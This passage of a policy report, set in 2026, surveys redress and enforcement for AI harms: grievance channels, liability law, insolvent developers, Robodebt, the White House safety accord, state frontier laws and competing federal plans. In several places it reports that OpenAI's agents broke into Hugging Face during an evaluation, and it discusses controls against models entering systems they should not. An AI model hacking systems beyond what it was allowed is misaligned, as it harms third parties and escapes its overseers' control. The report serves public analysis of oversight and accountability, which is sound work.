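With the outside route this uncertain, many people will complain to the company first. Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, from 2011, sets eight criteria for an effective grievance mechanism. Applied to the employer's channel, they would mean roughly this:

| Criterion | What the employer would need to do |
|---|---|
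| Legitimate | Have someone other than the original recruiter handle the complaint, and answer for its fairness |
| Accessible | Put the contact details in the rejection email, and accept complaints by phone |
| Predictable | State the stages, the deadline and the possible outcomes |
| Equitable | Give her the score and the main reasons for it, so that she can argue her case |
| Transparent | Keep her informed, and publish how many complaints succeed |
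| Rights-compatible | Not offer a shopping voucher in exchange for silence about age discrimination |
| A source of continuous learning | Look for patterns in complaints and report them to the vendor |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Consult applicants or their representatives about how the channel works |

A conscientious employer could meet most of these criteria cheaply, but legitimacy is hard because the employer would be judging a complaint against itself. The UN's commentary on the principle recommends that companies and complainants look for an agreed solution, and that an independent third party decide if they can't find one. A sector-wide recruitment ombudsman could fill that role for small employers. The complainant should still be able to go to court.

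The criteria also expose a gap in a newer kind of company decision, reporting users to the police. OpenAI reports having made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. In CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026), Caio Machado, a Harvard research fellow who also works with The Future Society, points out that this number doesn't show how often OpenAI wrongly flagged someone. People also describe violence when they write fiction or talk about their fears. Machado wants wrongly flagged users to be able to obtain redress. A complaint channel would do little for users who don't learn of a referral until the police arrive, so the company would have to notify them once doing so no longer endangered anyone.

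### Who has to prove what

A person who wants compensation usually has to sue, and what she must prove depends on the kind of claim.

The rejected applicant would naturally claim discrimination, but one rejection proves almost nothing. In the invented example, version 4.2 passed 31% of older applicants and 42% of younger ones in the vendor's March test. If the two groups were equally qualified, bias kept 11 of every 100 older applicants off the shortlist. But the tool rejected 69 of every 100, so the chance that bias explains any particular rejection is 11 in 69, or about 16%. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so on these figures alone, none of the 69 could show that bias had caused her own rejection.

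EU discrimination law helps rejected job applicants by shifting the burden of proof. Once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. Some countries also compensate people for discriminatory treatment even if they wouldn't have got the job, as Germany does with up to three months' pay. But the applicant still has to find those first facts. In 2012 the Court of Justice decided that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a judge may hold it against an employer if it refuses to disclose anything. EDRi therefore has a good case that people need an explanation before they sue.

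Negligence requires proof that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm. OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits in a US federal court over a mass shooting in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including one from the province's government. According to CIVICUS Lens, the 18-year-old attacker had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT months earlier, and OpenAI's staff had reviewed and banned the account without telling the police. The plaintiffs allege that company leaders overruled employees who wanted to report it. OpenAI maintains that the conversations didn't meet its threshold for reporting at the time.

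The families will probably have to convince a court that an AI company can owe a duty to strangers whom a user threatens, and that a call to the police would have prevented the attack. OpenAI has since said it would report the same activity under its revised criteria. That may be of limited help to the plaintiffs, because US courts generally don't accept a later improvement as proof of earlier negligence. Evidence is also hard to get. British Columbia obtained the attacker's chat logs only by suing, which an injured person without a government's resources might not be able to do.

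Under product liability, a victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove carelessness. American lawyers have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself, pursue product claims against the companion chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app.

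### Claims by groups

Group claims deal with two of the applicant's problems, weak individual evidence and small individual losses. Suppose the screener rejected 3,000 older applicants at the rates above. About 480 of them would otherwise have been shortlisted. If one in ten of those would have been hired, and each job was worth €10,000 more than what the person did instead, the total loss is about €480,000. That averages €160 per rejected applicant, too little to pay a lawyer, but together the applicants have a claim worth bringing and a sample large enough to reveal the bias.

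The AI Act allows group claims through the EU's system of representative actions, in which an approved organisation sues on behalf of many people. Iwańska and colleagues note that these actions cover only consumers. They could help people treated unfairly by a credit-scoring tool, but not job applicants, who aren't acting as consumers.

Job applicants have made more progress in the United States. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's recruitment software. In 2023 he sued Workday itself, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. A federal judge in California accepted in 2024 that a vendor could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants over 40. The court hasn't found that the software discriminated, but the case already gives vendors a reason to test for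 age bias, which New York City's hiring law doesn't require them to do.

### Liability laws in Europe and America

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company refused, the court could have presumed that it had broken its duty of care. If a victim proved a relevant breach, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's output. The Commission gave discrimination by a recruitment tool as an example of a claim that would become easier to prove.

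The directive would have given our applicant a way to get the vendor's March test, though she would still have had to show that the output caused her loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, which expressly covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not job loss or discrimination. The directive would help, for example, the family of a teenager whom a companion chatbot encouraged to self-harm.

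In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Deployers would mainly be liable if they substantially changed a system or misused it, and developers couldn't use their terms of service to waive liability. A Rhode Island bill from the same year covers injuries to people who weren't using the system. It would make the system's developer liable if a human who did the same thing would have been. If a coding agent entered a supplier's server, for example, the supplier wouldn't have to identify the flaw in the model.

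### Industry's case for limits

Companies usually begin by arguing, as BSA does, that developers can't control their customers' decisions. This is reasonable if a customer has altered the tool or ignored clear instructions, and the AI LEAD Act allows for both cases. It is less convincing when every customer uses the same unmodified product and gets the same biased results.

Trade associations also argue that existing law is enough, and that new liability rules would duplicate the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive. Discrimination law already forbids what happened to the applicant, but she lacks evidence. A narrow rule on disclosure would therefore duplicate little existing law.

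Broad liability could bankrupt small developers or persuade large ones to withdraw useful products such as medical chatbots. Some therefore want caps on damages, or legal protection for certified companies. Supporters of liability reply that without it victims pay for the harm themselves, and that companies which expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it. A cap is a workable compromise for ordinary accidents because it lets insurers calculate their largest loss, but it is risky for frontier models, where the worst accidents might cost far more than any cap.

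The best argument for limiting liability for failing to warn the police is that this liability can make a company report too many people. The families of victims can sue over a missed threat, while a user who was wrongly reported will often have no realistic claim. Machado worries that a broad duty to report would push companies to refer ambiguous conversations, and recommends a clear legal threshold with human review. This would protect users better than leaving companies to guess what a jury might later decide.

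### When the company can't pay

People who win a claim can collect only what the defendant can pay. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its platform before it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026).

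A bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company. Lenders with security over its assets are paid first, then the costs of the bankruptcy and certain other debts. Injured people usually share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. In a hypothetical case where 50 families had valid claims of $4 million each, the whole $32 million would pay them 16 cents on the dollar, even if no one else took a share.

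Character.AI says that the service will keep running and that user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Buyers in this kind of sale generally take the assets free of old claims, so the service can continue under an owner that isn't responsible for its earlier debts. Leaving out children's data is good for their privacy, but their conversations may be the main evidence in their families' lawsuits, so somebody has to preserve them.

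Families can look for another defendant. Garcia also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. In January 2026, the two companies agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. Victims of the hypothetical twelve-person chatbot firm would have no larger company to sue.

Compulsory insurance is the most direct way to ensure that people harmed by an AI system are compensated. The firm would need a policy before launch, as a driver does, and the insurer would pay valid claims even if the firm had closed. In 2020, the European Parliament recommended this for operators of high-risk AI, with strict liability (liability without proof of fault) and a cap of €2 million for death or injury. An insurer might also refuse to cover a chatbot that nobody had tested with distressed teenagers, which would stop some dangerous products before release.

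The drawback of compulsory insurance is that insurers may not want to sell it. They have little data on how often AI systems cause harm, and in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A law requiring cover that nobody sold would in effect ban the AI systems it applied to. Compulsory insurance therefore makes most sense where harms are frequent enough for insurers to price, and where small firms can do serious damage. No single policy would cover a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. American law addresses a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring each operator to buy a fixed amount of insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more.

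### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Two government schemes show how slow redress can be even when the defendant can pay. Australia's Robodebt, which used no machine learning, spread people's annual income evenly over the year, compared the result with their fortnightly welfare payments, and issued debt notices for the difference. This produced false debts for people with irregular earnings. ICAAD reports that the government claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people.

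Government lawyers advised in November 2014 that the scheme didn't comply with the legislation, but it started in July 2015 and ran until November 2019. Many recipients had to find years-old payslips to disprove a calculation that nobody had properly explained to them. Some appealed, and in 2017 a tribunal member began ruling that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't challenge those rulings and the tribunal didn't publish them, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the scheme continued.

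Australia's Robodebt scheme ended after Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, challenged it in court. The law firm Gordon Legal then pursued a class action. In November 2020 the government agreed to a settlement that included refunds, cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation, or about A$280 each for some 400,000 people. In September 2025, ten years after the first notices, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million after a public inquiry had uncovered new evidence.

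The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk classifier to select childcare benefit claims for scrutiny, and demanded full repayment from families it wrongly treated as fraudsters. ICAAD says this happened to around 26,000 families, and that the system disproportionately targeted people with dual nationality or from ethnic minorities. Parents, their lawyers and journalists exposed the scandal. Some families had been fighting the authority since 2014, but the government didn't announce a flat payment of €30,000 for each affected parent until December 2020.

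ICAAD wants more money for civil society groups, so it has a reason to stress their role, but the record in both cases supports its account. Starting with a flat payment seems right when thousands of people have similar claims, because nobody has to prove an exact loss before receiving anything. Dutch parents who lost more than €30,000 had to go through individual assessments, which have taken far longer. In 2026 thousands of parents were still waiting for compensation.

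## Who enforces the proposals, and what follows a breach

Courts can make a company compensate the people its AI system harmed, usually years afterwards. Enforcement of a standard can start as soon as a company breaks it, even if nobody has been harmed yet. A proposal is enforceable to the extent that it names a consequence for a breach and a body able to impose it. Some proposals name neither, while others would let an official take a model off the market.

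### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page pledge on frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives its name as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

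The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then commits to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
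2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses the same things.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the staff and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

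The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them from a White House statement:

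| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum company standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a compliance meeting of a board committee made up of independent directors |

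The companies must also publish a process for keeping models out of systems they shouldn't enter, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

The dates make the accord easier to check, because on 1 January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. But the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and "aim to hold" a meeting is only a promise to try. The auditor reports to the board, and the company has no duty to publish the findings. A board could receive a damning report in March and the public might never hear of it, although the accord presents the four layers as a reason for public confidence.

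The accord also sets no safety standard. The auditor assesses whether the controls work as the company intended, so a developer with weak controls could pass. The board committee may have limited power over a founder. Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace its directors.

There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". In October the task force's leaders warned companies that slow reporting and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", but they named no consequence and discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting.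 That meeting started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The period ends in mid-February 2027.

A pledge can still gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that announced an audit and never commissioned one. But Duball noted that when Trump listed agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

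The Dumfries House Principles are no more enforceable than the accord, since a company can depart from them without breaking any law.

### Scoring companies on their promises

Outsiders can make breaking a pledge more damaging for a company by checking compliance and publishing the results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that companies began making in 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

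The researchers could score only what a company had made public, so a zero doesn't prove that it leaves its models unguarded. The rubric measured whether a company had disclosed the promised practices, so even the top score couldn't establish that those practices would contain an agent. OpenAI received the top score, and less than a year later its agents broke into Hugging Face.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies also promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish a framework for managing severe risks. Four more joined later. METR counted 12 companies with published policies in December 2025. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety tests, which Google published weeks later, according to *Time*. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and the pledge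 gave nobody the authority to settle the dispute.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their safety practices generally, not only on their promises. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people.

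These grades involve more judgement than a yes-or-no rubric, and the institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. A customer choosing between two developers, or an engineer with two job offers, can still use them. But the grades affect a developer only if such people care about them, so a D may do very little harm to a developer whose customers want the cheapest model.

### Contracts and membership rules

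A contract gives at least one party other than the vendor the right to act on a breach. An employer that buys a hiring screener could require the vendor to keep the pass rate for older applicants at no less than 0.80 of the rate for younger ones, and to allow a yearly audit. If the ratio fell to 0.74, the employer could stop paying or sue. A rejected applicant usually couldn't sue under the contract, because she isn't a party to it. An employer that likes the tool may also decide not to enforce the requirement.

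The largest customers can use contracts almost like regulation. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its plan for a federal law, would bar US agencies from using frontier systems that haven't undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and from buying products that rely on such systems in sensitive settings. The penalty is a lost sale, which may matter more to a developer than a small fine. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the plan is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The government can't reject unevaluated models until someone has decided what counts as a proper evaluation.

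Membership bodies can expel a company that breaks their rules. A developer expelled from an information-sharing group such as the Frontier Model Forum would lose access to other members' warnings but could still sell its models.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and fines those that break them. It can also suspend or expel a firm and bar individual brokers from the industry.

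FINRA's power comes from federal law. With few exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to it, so expulsion ends the firm's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm can then go to court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

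A body that AI companies set up by themselves would have no legal backing. If it fined a developer, the developer could resign and keep selling the same model. Congress could solve this by making membership a condition of releasing frontier models and by having an agency oversee the body, as the SEC oversees FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator.

Even then, the AI body would be weaker than FINRA in some ways. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one without much effect on its budget or on investors. A frontier body might have fewer than ten members, and each would pay a large share of its costs. Expelling one could cut off millions of users, so the threat might not be credible. FINRA's examiners can also check a firm's accounts against detailed rules, such as those on keeping customers' money separate. Nobody has a comparably precise rule for deciding whether a coding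 agent is safe enough to release.

### What state laws require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, which OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* presents as a shared core that other states should adopt:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and normally have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.
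- **New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- **Illinois's SB 315** adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. It also sets rules on the auditor's access, on keeping records and on publishing results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

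Other state measures prepare for AI auditing. In 2026, California's legislature passed a new version of SB 813, which has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations. A companion measure, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing that could lead to a bill in 2027.

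*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that many of the laws require the same few measures, including a safety framework, its publication and a risk assessment. The laws are similar partly because of what companies were already doing. Several developers had written safety frameworks before any law required them, so they have to do little new to comply with a law that makes them publish one.

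Audit requirements make more difference to enforcement. California doesn't require audits, so its attorney general will learn that a developer has ignored its own framework only if something goes wrong or an employee reports it. In Illinois, which requires audits, the developer still writes most of the framework that the auditor checks.

A $1 million fine under SB 53 is less than a day's revenue for any developer above the law's $500 million annual revenue threshold. The EU's AI Act allows larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

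### What California's suit against OpenAI tests

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Officials had earlier said that the attack fell below the threshold for a mandatory report under SB 53, the state's frontier law. The case therefore tests whether a state can hold a developer responsible for weak safeguards when the harm was too limited to require a report under its own law.

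Much will depend on what OpenAI knew. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack. If accurate, the report would help California argue that the company could have foreseen the danger. The court may also have to decide how far a developer is responsible for an attack that none of its staff ordered. Plaintiffs in a separate private class action argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

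A win for California would let other states act against careless developers without waiting for a new statute. This approach would be slow and uncertain, because a court would be deciding in 2027 or later what safeguards were reasonable in July 2026. Unlike a published standard, the judgment would come too late for a developer to follow when testing or releasing the model. If California loses, supporters of detailed legislation will have a stronger case.

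### Power to stop a release

The federal government has already held back models without a law that sets out when it may do so. In June 2026, federal officials in effect limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls this a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Yet an executive order from the same month only invited developers to give security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

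ARI complains that the administration has been preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". That is a serious defect even if every decision was right, because the developer can't tell what it has to fix and the public can't tell whether officials acted on evidence of danger or to help a competitor. This informal pressure has a severe consequence but no published standard. Most voluntary schemes have nearly the opposite problem, a published standard with little consequence for breaching it.

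Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the developer can challenge the decision in court. Such an order works only if the developer is technically able to carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The bill would not address copies that had already been stolen.

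### The federal plans compared

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal law. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans, both from June 2026, with ARI's. It also includes a hypothetical body that fully copies FINRA, the model Google DeepMind's Hassabis prefers. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US Commerce Department and tests AI models.

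| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2026) | A full copy of FINRA | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | The developer writes its framework, and CAISI develops standards for assessing it | The developer writes its framework, and the law lists what it must cover | The industry body, with a government agency's approval | A federal regulator, which can't allow less protection than in the previous cycle |
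| Who checks | A private auditor every year, and CAISI before release | An independent evaluator, who publishes a review | The body's own examiners | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by licensed private verifiers |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Fines that rise with repeated violations and with global revenue | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Penalties set by statute, with no amounts |
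| Can the government stop a release? | No | Perhaps, since the plan offers lawmakers several options | Indirectly, if only members may release models | Yes, for 72 hours, and longer if it goes to court |
| State law | Congress would override state laws on the same frontier risks | A narrow override, and only if the federal law is at least as strict as the plan | Depends on the statute | Following federal law is enough only where it protects people at least as well |

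The leading developer could set the hacking threshold in its safety framework so high that its new coding agent could break into most company networks without reaching it.

Under OpenAI's plan, the auditor would confirm that the developer had followed its framework. CAISI would test the agent and might recommend stronger safeguards, but the developer could release the agent anyway if it published the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the agent without penalty.

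Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator would publish any disagreement with the developer's risk assessment. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, and lawmakers had chosen the stronger options, a government agency could seek to ban further releases until the developer fixed the problem. But one suggested safeguard against government overreach would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, so it might have no grounds to act if the evaluator was too lenient. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and randomly assigning the best ones to reduce this danger.

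ARI's plan handles this case best because government examiners would check whether the framework was adequate as well as whether the developer had followed it, so they would reject the threshold itself. ARI modelled these examiners on the Federal Reserve staff who permanently supervise the largest banks. If private verifiers later took over some compliance checks, the government would still judge adequacy.

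ARI would limit its proposed emergency power to senior officials named in the statute, who could order a developer to halt work or recall a model. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This process is far better than an unexplained request to delay a launch. The plan's main weakness is that it needs many federal employees who understand frontier models as well as the developers do. ARI wants special hiring authority and dedicated funding for them, but concedes that the government probably couldn't keep up with continuous examination as the industry grows.

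Anthropic later circulated a confidential bill in Congress that was weaker than its published plan. Politico published the bill in October. Under it, the government could block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

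#### The fight over state law

OpenAI wants one national set of frontier rules and warns of "chaos at the state level". A developer subject to fifty different reporting deadlines would waste some effort. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that any override of state law should be "surgical" and leave states free to legislate on matters such as child safety.

This disagreement has done a lot to delay federal legislation. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification organisations (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). It also required audits and allowed for civil penalties (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). In return, it would have restricted state AI laws for three years.

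Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said this did not justify overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes his view that state laws already do far more for child safety and consumer protection. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged it harmful overall because the override was so sweeping. Both objections make sense, since the draft imposed duties on a few large developers and would have removed protections for people harmed by different kinds of systems.

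A July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defined deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excluded access given mainly for development or evaluation. This left another gap. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any duty that began with deployment would have applied. ARI's definition avoids this gap by including internal use.

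By early December, Congress had three major proposals before it, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. None of the three is law. In November, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

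### The arguments over self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation first cite the companies' expertise. Trump defended the accord by saying that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. ARI, which wants a strong regulator, also accepts that the companies have the deepest technical knowledge. Companies can also move faster than legislators. The six signatories went from a pledge to a list of deadlines in about nine weeks, while House Speaker Mike Johnson was telling reporters that technical advances had made Congress's earlier ideas for AI legislation obsolete.

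Voluntary measures can also make binding ones easier to adopt. Legislators in California could require safety frameworks partly because developers had shown they could write them. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start", and its text allows for later laws. Companies do have fair reason, after the restrictions of June 2026, to worry about how officials would use broader powers.

The case against self-regulation is mostly about incentives. A developer that delays a model to keep a pledge may lose customers to one that doesn't, so the pressure to break the pledge is greatest when keeping it would lose the most business. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in these race dynamics will reduce the harm. Developers can also rewrite their safety commitments whenever they like. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns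 day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the September meeting's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Experience in other industries mostly supports the critics. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care, which at first had no real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable non-members. Joining reassured the public but changed little at the plants. Nuclear operators, however, did better with a body they founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Its inspectors rate each plant, the ratings affect what the operator pays for insurance, and a government regulator can shut the plant down.

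The White House accord looks more like early Responsible Care. Companies should help write the technical rules, because officials would write worse ones without them. But their expertise doesn't justify letting them decide whether they have broken the rules or what should happen if they have. Publishing the auditors' findings would be an easy first improvement, since outsiders could then at least see which promises the companies had kept.

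### Six levels of enforceability

| Level | Example | Who enforces it | What triggers action | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | White House accord | Nobody named | A missed deadline or broken promise | Criticism, and conceivably a lawsuit for deception |
| Public scoring | AI Safety Index | Researchers, then customers, employees and the press | A poor grade | Embarrassment, and perhaps lost sales or staff |
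| Contract or membership rule | OpenAI's proposed limits on government purchases | The customer or the other members | A missing evaluation or a broken term | A lost sale, damages or expulsion |
| Industry body with sanctions | Hassabis's standards body, if Congress made membership compulsory | The body, under a government agency | A breach of the body's rules | A fine, suspension or expulsion from the market |
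| Regulator with fines | California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Failure to publish, report or follow the safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Power to block a release | ARI's emergency orders | Named federal officials, then a court | Present or imminent severe harm | A 72-hour halt or recall, which a court can extend |
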